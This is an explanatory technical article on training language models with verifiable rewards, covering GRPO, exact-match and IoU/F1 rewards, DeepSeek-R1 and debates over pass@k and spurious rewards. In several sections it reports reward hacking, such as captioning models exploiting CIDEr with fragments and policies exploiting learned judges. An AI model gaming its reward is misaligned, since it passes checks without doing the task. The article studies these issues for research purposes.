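# Rewarding reasoning models by checking answers against gold labels: exact match, mathematics verifiers, IoU and F1, and where they stop working

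## How a gold answer becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a question, a fixed rule scores each one, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the most common form, the rule only compares the attempt's final answer with a correct answer stored in the dataset. Developers use RLVR mainly on reasoning models, which write out long working before they give an answer. The idea is older than the name, which comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open training recipe in which a verification function replaced the learned reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remarks that updating a model on whether its answer was correct is close to the textbook definition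 of reinforcement learning.

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every possible token a probability, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, and a *rollout* is a single response sampled from it. The *gold label* is the stored correct answer, such as a number, an option letter, a box in an image or a short text. The *verifier*, or checker, is the program or model that determines whether, or how closely, an answer matches the gold label.

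### One training step

Take a question that Lambert uses: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? The gold label is 77.

A training step begins with the policy answering the same question several times. These answers, called rollouts, differ because each token is drawn at random, and together they form a group. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) samples eight rollouts per question, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) samples 64. The example here assumes eight.

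The next step is to extract the final answer from each response. The prompt tells the model to put this answer in a fixed place, often inside the typesetting command that draws a box around a formula. A short pattern-matching script extracts whatever is there and discards the rest of the response. Suppose two rollouts end in 77, three end in 78 because the model counted 1 as a prime, two end in 75 because it forgot the 2, and one has no answer in the box.

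The verifier then scores each extracted answer. For plain exact match, *StructVRM* (2025) gives the rule as:

r = 1 if the predicted answer equals the gold label, and r = 0 otherwise.

So the two rollouts that end in 77 earn 1 and the other six earn 0. An answer of 78 would earn 0, the same as an empty box.

Many recipes add a *format reward* for putting the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds the accuracy and format rewards with equal weight. If each is worth one point, a correct rollout in the proper format scores 2, and a wrong one in the proper format scores 1. The format reward depends only on the tags, so it gives careful reasoning and nonsense the same score. The example below omits the format reward.

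The raw rewards do not go straight into the update. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, first turns each reward into an *advantage*, a measure of how much better the rollout did than the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of rollouts and std is the standard deviation. An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and trouble of training that network. The formula works with rewards from any source, and *DeepSeekMath* itself used a learned reward model.

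With two correct rollouts out of eight, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the population standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages always sum to zero, and here the two positive ones offset the six negative ones.

| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
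|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Last comes the update. The optimizer nudges the model's parameters so as to raise this quantity, averaged over the tokens of each rollout and over the rollouts of the group:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

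The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled. When A is positive, raising ρ increases the objective until ρ reaches 1 + ε, where clipping removes any further gain. When A is negative, lowering ρ increases the objective until ρ reaches 1 − ε. The KL term, weighted by β, penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Lambert notes that many later reasoning recipes drop this term. Training then moves on to new questions and, over a long run, returns to the old ones.

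The formula for A does not depend on position within the response, so every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. Suppose one of the two successful rollouts first listed 9 as a prime and later corrected the mistake. The tokens containing the mistake and the tokens correcting it all get +1.73. A rollout that lists all eight primes correctly but gets the last addition wrong receives −0.58 on every token, including the correct list. Over many questions and rollouts, habits that tend to lead to correct answers should be reinforced, but any single update can also reinforce mistakes and penalize correct steps. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a finer-grained process reward, in which a second model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it. That variant did better in its experiments, but it requires a learned model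 to judge the steps.

GRPO averages over tokens by dividing each rollout's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a length bias and argues that it may explain part of the growth in response length that others had attributed to better reasoning.

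### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so subtracting the mean leaves 0. The standard deviation is also 0, which would make the advantage 0/0. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, so the advantage is 0. The group then contributes only the KL penalty to the update, even though the model may have generated thousands of tokens for each rollout.

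In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one question equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average direction that makes the correct rollouts more probable and the average direction that makes the wrong ones more probable. This holds for the first step after sampling, ignoring clipping and the KL term. The standard deviation in the formula's denominator therefore scales the whole update. Although a lone success gets a large advantage, 2.65, the multiplier on the question's update is only 0.331, compared with 0.5 for an even split.

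A group gives no training signal when its rollouts are all correct or all wrong. If the policy solves a question with probability p, this happens to a group of G rollouts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, the probability is about 10% for a question the policy solves one time in four and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using the success rate of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, over 64 attempts at each problem. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and at 64 the share is still 17%. These figures are for a fixed model on an unfiltered collection, and the share can be lower in a real training run. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to assess image quality, reports that 3,282 of 20,832 groups, or 15.75%, gave no signal.

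Developers have two common remedies. One is to filter beforehand, keeping only questions that the starting model solves, say, 20 to 80% of the time. The other is the dynamic sampling of *DAPO* (2025), which draws extra questions and discards every group that is all correct or all wrong until the batch is full. *DAPO* reports reaching the same performance sooner, but *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that a chart counting only learning steps leaves out the compute spent on extra rollouts. It calculates that getting at least one success and one failure takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts on average, which is 3 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 10%. In *MR-IQA-2*, dynamic sampling removed the uniform groups and slightly improved the results, but it needed 1.87 times as many rollouts and about 40% more training time, and the final system went back to plain GRPO.

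Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation at all. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the division introduces a difficulty bias by giving different questions different weights. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean, so the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. Lambert worries that omitting the division gives less weight to questions where only one or two rollouts succeed, which may be the most instructive ones. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the hardest quarter of questions reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But their simulated policy had a separate parameter for each question, so the simulation could not test the effect of progress on one question helping or harming another, as it can in a language model.

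### Graded rewards: IoU, F1 and mAP

When an answer can be partly right, the reward can be a number between 0 and 1 instead of a simple pass or fail. Three scores from computer vision and information retrieval account for most of these partial rewards.

*Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are aligned and one is then shifted 50 pixels to the right, they share 50 × 100 = 5,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000. Their IoU is 1/3, even though half of each box overlaps the other. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0.

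*F1* scores answers with several items. If an image contains four gold objects and the model outputs five boxes, three of which match a gold object, precision, the share of outputs that are right, is 3/5 = 0.60. Recall, the share of gold items found, is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. A model cannot raise F1 by listing everything, since precision falls, or by naming only its surest object, since recall falls. F1 also needs a rule for what counts as a match, which for boxes is usually a minimum IoU. At a minimum of 0.5, the two shifted boxes above would not match.

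*Mean average precision* (mAP), the standard score for object detection, is the area under the precision-recall curve for each object class, averaged over the classes, as DigitalOcean explains. The PASCAL VOC contest uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5 to count a box as correct, according to Intel's *FPGA AI Suite* (2024), while the COCO version in NeuroBench's *COCO mAP* averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

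Graded rewards go into the same advantage formula. Four rollouts with IoUs of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.224, so their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Graded rewards are rarely all equal within a group, so the advantages are rarely all zero. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, IoUs of 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 would produce the same four advantages, and training would reinforce the best of four terrible boxes as strongly as the best of four decent ones.

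### What else can supply the reward

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sorts post-training methods by what judges the model's responses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates given responses, preference tuning relies on a learned judge, and RLVR on a program.

The learned judge is a preference model, a neural network trained on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. It can score an explanation of opportunity cost for clarity and helpfulness, which string comparison cannot do. However, the policy may drift toward responses that score well without being better, which is called reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* cites this risk as a reason for not using such models on reasoning tasks. A deterministic verifier can still fail by passing a wrong solution or rejecting a right one, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recognizes only the first failure.

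For code, the reward usually comes from unit tests. To test a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number, a script runs it and checks whether the tenth is 55, along with a few other cases. The dataset stores inputs and expected outputs but no gold program, and any program that passes the tests gets the reward. Some setups scale the reward by the fraction of tests passed.

Proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle are stricter than a comparison with a gold answer such as 77, because they check every step of the argument rather than only the final answer. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) explains that each step of a formal proof either produces an error or leads to a new valid state, and that the proof is complete when no goals remain.

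### When the right output can vary

Some writers say that tasks with more than one acceptable answer have *non-deterministic outputs*, which does not refer to the randomness of sampling. Papers also use "non-verifiable" in different senses. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) uses it for tasks with subjective criteria, such as beauty or creativity, while *StructVRM* uses it for problems where someone must work out whether two expressions mean the same thing. These difficulties need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish three situations.

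Sometimes the same answer can be written in many forms, such as 1/2, 0.5 or 50%. One gold label is still sufficient, but the verifier must treat equivalent forms as equal. Exact string match rejects correct answers written differently from the label, but symbolic algebra software can often check whether two forms are equivalent.

Other tasks have several correct answers and a reliable test for all of them. Asked for two primes that add up to 20, a model may give 3 and 17 or 7 and 13. Checking against a gold label of "3 and 17" would wrongly reject the second pair, while a few lines of code that test whether both numbers are prime and add up to 20 would accept either. *ReSyn* (2026) therefore trains on questions paired with verifiers. Lambert recalls that RLVR was nearly called "RL with Ground Truth rewards", and he distinguishes the two because a checking function can work where no single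 true answer exists.

Other tasks have no agreed test of what is acceptable, such as writing a poem about a goldfish, summarizing a text for a busy reader, or giving advice on a quarrel. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes success in such cases as ambiguous and multidimensional, with many valid outputs that each satisfy a request only in part. Scoring rollouts by their overlap with a gold poem is possible, but the score would measure little besides resemblance to one good poem among many.

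## From task metrics to DeepSeek-R1 (up to January 2025)

### Evaluation scores become rewards

For years, researchers in machine translation and image captioning scored their systems with formulas that measure overlap with human-written references, but trained them to predict each next word of a reference from the reference's earlier words. A model trained this way gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, and its training ignores the score the whole sentence will receive. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) addressed both problems by letting the model write a complete sentence and using the sentence's score as the reward.

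For translation, the score was BLEU, which measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference and penalizes outputs that are too short. For news headlines, it was ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's two-word sequences that the output reproduces. The learning rule, REINFORCE, raises the probability of a sampled sentence when its reward exceeds an estimate of the average reward and lowers it otherwise, much as the advantage does in GRPO. Starting from a random model failed because sensible sentences are too rare when each position has some 10,000 possible words. The researchers therefore started with an imitation-trained model and phased in training on the reward, beginning with the last two or three words of each sentence. BLEU on German-English translation rose from 17.74 to 20.73, and ROUGE-2 on headlines rose from 13.01 to 16.22. The gains were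 specific to the chosen metric. The headline model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 in BLEU, worse than the 8.16 from imitation alone.

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) used CIDEr as the reward, which scores a caption by its similarity to several human captions of the same image. Each sampled caption was compared with the one the model would produce at test time, so only captions that scored higher than the model's usual output became more likely. The best CIDEr score on the MSCOCO captioning benchmark rose from 104.9 to 114.7. The researchers also found an early case of reward hacking. When the scoring left out the marker that ends a sentence, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains, even though this version of CIDEr already had protections against gaming. Counting the end marker as a word fixed this.

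*DCN+* (Xiong, Zhong and Socher, 2017) rewarded a question-answering model for the F1 word overlap between the passage it picked out of a document and the gold answer. In the paper's example, the gold answer is "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017". Under imitation training, "Warriors", which is also correct, scores no better than "history". F1 gives "history" 0, while "Warriors" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/7, for an F1 of 0.25, which is better but still low for an answer most readers would accept. The reward made a modest difference on the SQuAD benchmark, where removing it lowered F1 by 1.0 point and exact match by 0.7 points.

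*Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to object detection. One reward counted the gold boxes that the model had matched and subtracted 0.3 for each duplicate box, so that the model couldn't collect matches just by drawing many boxes around everything. Another, aimed at mAP, raised the score on the COCO benchmark from 39.2 to 54.3. This gain was far larger than those in translation, and it didn't require the specialized training tricks that detection systems usually need.

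### Checking answers to mathematics problems

Overlap with a reference only approximates the quality of a translation. Word problems with numerical answers allow a more direct test, which researchers began to use in 2022 on models that write out their reasoning.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write a rationale before each answer, kept only the rationales that ended in the gold answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. They repeated the cycle with the improved model. For questions the model got wrong, they showed it the gold answer as a hint and asked for a rationale leading to it. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model did about as well as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. *STaR* trains the model only on successes, whereas GRPO also makes failed attempts less likely. Because the filter checks only the answer and each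 question has five options, a worthless rationale followed by a random guess passes one time in five.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, they compared feedback on the final answer (an outcome reward) with feedback on each step (a process reward). Outcome feedback led to about as few wrong answers as process feedback and needed less labeling, but getting the reasoning right as well required process feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. Their best results cut the final-answer error from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the rate of faulty reasoning among solutions with correct final answers from 14.0% to 3.4%. At the earlier rate, about one in seven of the solutions that an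 answer check would reward contained faulty reasoning.

### *Tülu 3* names the method

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues introduced the term RLVR in *Tülu 3* (November 2024). They describe the method as a simplified form of approaches like *STaR* and acknowledge earlier work that had used it for mathematics alone. Their contribution was to make it one stage of a general training recipe, after SFT and preference tuning. A response earned 10 points if the verifier marked it correct, 0 if incorrect, and −10 if it did not finish within the length limit. They trained with PPO.

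The original RLVR training set had 29,946 prompts. Of these, 7,473 came from GSM8K and 7,500 from MATH, a collection of competition problems. For both, the verifier compared the extracted answer with the gold label. The other half of the set, 14,973 prompts, had no gold answers. These prompts were instructions with a checkable constraint, such as a minimum number of words, and each type of constraint had its own checking function.

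The table shows scores before and after the RLVR stage for three model sizes. IFEval tests whether a model obeys the kind of constraints used in training.

| Benchmark | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Safety average | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 85.5 → 86.7 |

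These gains are small, except on MATH for the largest model, and they are in skills close to those the verifiers tested. For the smallest model, the average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Some of its runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues found that average scores usually fell as the policy drifted further from its starting point, an effect they call overoptimization. Adding a learned reward model's score to the verifier's made the results noisier, so they used the verifier alone.

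### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek used the same kind of reward on a much larger scale and without the earlier stages. Its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token. DeepSeek skipped SFT because its researchers suspected that human examples would restrict the model to human ways of reasoning, and that they often leave out useful steps such as checking one's work.

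The only reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. For mathematics problems, an answer counted as accurate if it matched the gold label. For programming contest problems, a compiler ran the model's code on predefined test cases.

At each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, giving 512 responses per step and about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. The length limit rose from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and response length jumped at that point.

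DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes exact match unusually reliable. The average accuracy of a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average human contestant's score.

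The model's responses also became much longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning, which the researchers call an "aha moment". The reward had no term for length, checking or changing course. Most likely, responses with these habits reached the right answer more often, so training reinforced the habits along with the answers. GRPO's length bias may also have contributed to the longer responses.

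*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they judge the outcome or the steps: the researchers had observed reward hacking in large-scale training, retraining the reward models takes a lot of computation, and they complicate the whole process. The worry is about scale, since each additional training step gives the policy another chance to find a response that the learned judge overrates, and R1-Zero trained for thousands of steps. It is therefore compatible with the finding by Uesato and colleagues that step-level feedback improved the reasoning, and with DeepSeek's own earlier *DeepSeekMath*, where a process reward did better. An exact comparison with a whole number leaves far less to exploit but does not check the reasoning.

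### What the rule left untrained

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model also did poorly on tasks its reward did not cover. It won 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers to general requests against those of a reference model.

The final DeepSeek-R1 won 87.6%, after four further stages. First, the team collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and fine-tuned the base model on them. The second stage was reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. In the third, the team sampled responses from the model, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned again on these and on data for writing and other non-reasoning tasks. The last stage was reinforcement learning with rewards from both rules and preference models. Scores for the intermediate models give a rough idea of what each stage contributed.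 ArenaHard is another test with a language-model judge.

| Model and latest training stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval | ArenaHard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: rule-based rewards only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1: SFT on readable reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2: rule-based rewards | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 55.8 |
| Dev3: SFT with non-reasoning data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 62.1 |
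| R1: rules and preference models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 | 87.6 |

Between Dev1 and Dev2, rule-based training added 15 points on AIME but fewer than 6 on AlpacaEval, and the ArenaHard score fell. The last stage added 1.7 points on AIME and 25.5 on AlpacaEval. It combined preference models with rule-based rewards, so the effect of the preference models can't be isolated from the table. But the rules are unlikely to have caused most of the AlpacaEval gain, since they had added so little in the earlier stage.

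The AlpacaEval and ArenaHard gains may partly reflect preferences that language-model judges share. To train its helpfulness model, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of responses and had DeepSeek-V3 pick the better one in each, using ArenaHard's prompt format. A policy trained to score well with one such judge may also score well with another, even if its usefulness to people has improved less than the scores suggest. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe.

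To reduce language mixing, DeepSeek added another reward from the second stage on, equal to the share of words in the model's reasoning that belonged to the target language. This reward is computed automatically and needs no gold label. It slightly lowered task performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable text. The final R1 also scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 versus 88.1) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5 versus 75.8).

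DeepSeek used rewards from the preference models only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* says that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing and that, where no reliable judge exists, "scaling up pure RL methods remains an open challenge." For such tasks, the team relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Answer checking made R1 famous, but much of the model's general usefulness therefore came from other methods.

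### Does training add new abilities?

DeepSeek describes R1-Zero as developing advanced strategies by itself. A more modest reading is that the base model could already solve these problems now and then, and that training made it do so more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea with a measure called pass@k. A problem counts as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Given n samples, of which c are correct, the estimate is:

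pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With k = 1, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, it can be high even when the model rarely succeeds. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in 100 has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%.

The study compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models generally overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. The next table shows results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 others held back for testing.

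| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled single-attempt accuracy on both sets and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, while pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than 4. So pass@256 fell mainly late in the run, when the model was also learning little that carried over to new problems. Training did not always push pass@256 below the base model's. After 150 steps, it was 97.2 on the easier MATH500 benchmark, slightly above the base model's 96.2, and three of the six algorithms in the study narrowly beat the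 base model's pass@256 on the test problems.

The sets of solved problems are consistent with the modest interpretation. Given many attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

A model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by chance, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME. Results in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every unit test, followed the same pattern.

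These checks are less reliable than they look. The paper prints one base-model solution as an example of correct reasoning, but the solution contains two arithmetic errors. The task is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel out, so its answer, 73, is correct. One example does not overturn the result, especially since the trained models also reached some answers through bad reasoning, but it shows why a later metric, CoT-Pass@K, requires valid reasoning as well as a correct answer.

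One possible reason for the limit is that GRPO gets no signal from a group without a correct rollout, so a model cannot learn from problems beyond its reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument. It accepts the finding for standard RLVR but argues that a suitable curriculum can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, avoids the problem because the stronger model supplies the successful solutions. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored higher than its base model at every k, so the network itself had room to learn more.

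How far this applies to R1-Zero is uncertain. The detailed experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model for at most 450 steps, and the study did not settle whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model. Better reliability also matters, because someone who asks a question once benefits from a higher pass@1, while 256 attempts are of little use without a way to recognize the correct one.

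### Can a random reward work too?

If training mostly brings out abilities that are already there, perhaps the reward need not be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by assigning rewards at random. GRPO training with these rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when gold labels were used. Rewarding incorrect answers raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding the format alone raised it by 13.8, according to the first version of the abstract.

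This is puzzling because a random reward doesn't depend on what a response contains, so on average it should leave the model's habits unchanged. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the clipping in GRPO's objective, and a small calculation shows how that could work. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and stops lowering it at 0.8 times. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so clipping limits only its losses, at 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.01, clipping limits both gains and losses, at 0.012 and 0.008. Random rewards can therefore favor whatever the model already tends to do.

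Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code without running it, and it tends to do better at mathematics when it reasons this way. The share of its responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards. The Llama3 and OLMo2 model families often gained nothing from the same rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that Qwen had already seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards produced consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorization in the newer Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama or OLMo.

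Some of the gain may not require training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. A low starting score can make any training look effective. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. They argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt can achieve without training. The same caution applies to some of the pass@1 gains reported by Yue and colleagues, who gave the base models no worked examples and noticed that these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

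Contamination does not explain every gain from random rewards, though. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting results, in which random rewards produced large gains in some experiments and no consistent benefit, or even harm, in others. *Checking the Checkers* cites further work in which models outside the Qwen family also gained and the clipping bias was too weak to carry a useful signal. That work suggests that the gains depend instead on the strength of the starting model. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, but it also notes that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. Contamination is therefore the best-supported explanation for the headline result on MATH-500.

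For DeepSeek's models, the clipping explanation looks especially weak. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a token's probability had to rise to more than 11 times its old value before clipping had any effect, and clipping could never limit a fall in probability. The starting model's existing knowledge is harder to dismiss as an explanation. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the base model's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The paper credits the pretrained model with much of the potential, and says that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

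## Exact-match and graded rewards for visual reasoning (February and March 2025)

### Counting objects for $2.62

On February 3, 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-V*, published code that applied the same kind of reward to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, which has two billion parameters, to count the items in images from CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. As with R1-Zero, the reward is the sum of an accuracy reward, here for exactly the right number, and a format reward. They trained the model using GRPO without SFT beforehand, with eight rollouts per question.

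After 100 steps, accuracy on 200 counting questions from SuperCLEVR had risen from 48.0% to 82.5%. SuperCLEVR's images are also computer-rendered but show vehicles, so the questions tested the model outside its training domain. The run took 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs and cost $2.62, or about 66 cents per GPU-hour.

Chen and colleagues drew attention with the claim that their trained 2B model beat a model with 72 billion parameters on the out-of-domain test. Half an hour of training on one narrow skill can therefore make up for a 36-fold difference in size on that skill, but this doesn't show that the small model is better at vision or reasoning in general. They apparently tested the 72B model as released, whereas they had trained the 2B model entirely on the kind of question used in the test. In a broader experiment, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, trained the same 2B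 model with GRPO on a mixture of visual questions, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks barely changed, going from 20.5 to 20.3.

Even the gain in counting is hard to interpret. According to a later note in the R1-V repository, the "2b base model" scored 86% on SuperCLEVR when it answered directly instead of reasoning first, and forced reasoning may harm a model this small. The note doesn't make clear whether this model had gone through any reinforcement learning. But it describes 86% as "much higher", which fits a comparison with 48.0% better than one with 82.5%, a difference of only seven questions out of 200. If 86% is the untrained model's score, the training mostly repaired damage done by the instruction to reason, and a simpler prompt would have worked as well without any training.

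Results from two other papers make this reading more plausible. In *Reason-RFT* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), accuracy on a related CLEVR task dropped sharply and then recovered within the first 100 steps, as the model switched from direct answers to written reasoning. The paper also shows a question that the model answered correctly until training made it reason first. *R1-Zero’s “Aha Moment” in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on instruction-tuned models, such as the one in R1-V, often produces trivial reasoning.

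The counting task is also easy to learn. SWIFT's *Complete Multimodal GRPO Experiment Workflow*, a tutorial for an open-source training toolkit, uses R1-V's task to train a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The success rate rose from 0.4 to about 1 during training, and SWIFT calls the task simple. The model settled into listing the objects one by one and then giving the total, in 60 to 80 tokens. By then the standard deviation of the rewards had fallen below 0.1, so the model could learn little more from most groups of sampled answers.

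Geometry is a better test of the method than counting because the task is harder and the test set is larger. The R1-V repository includes results on a version of GEOQA, a set of problems about diagrams, in which the model has to give the value instead of choosing an option. Training used about 8,000 problems, and the test set has 735. Qwen2-VL-7B improved from 30.63% to 38.72% after two passes over the data, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 35.41% to 47.48% after one. Both gains are smaller than the gain in counting.

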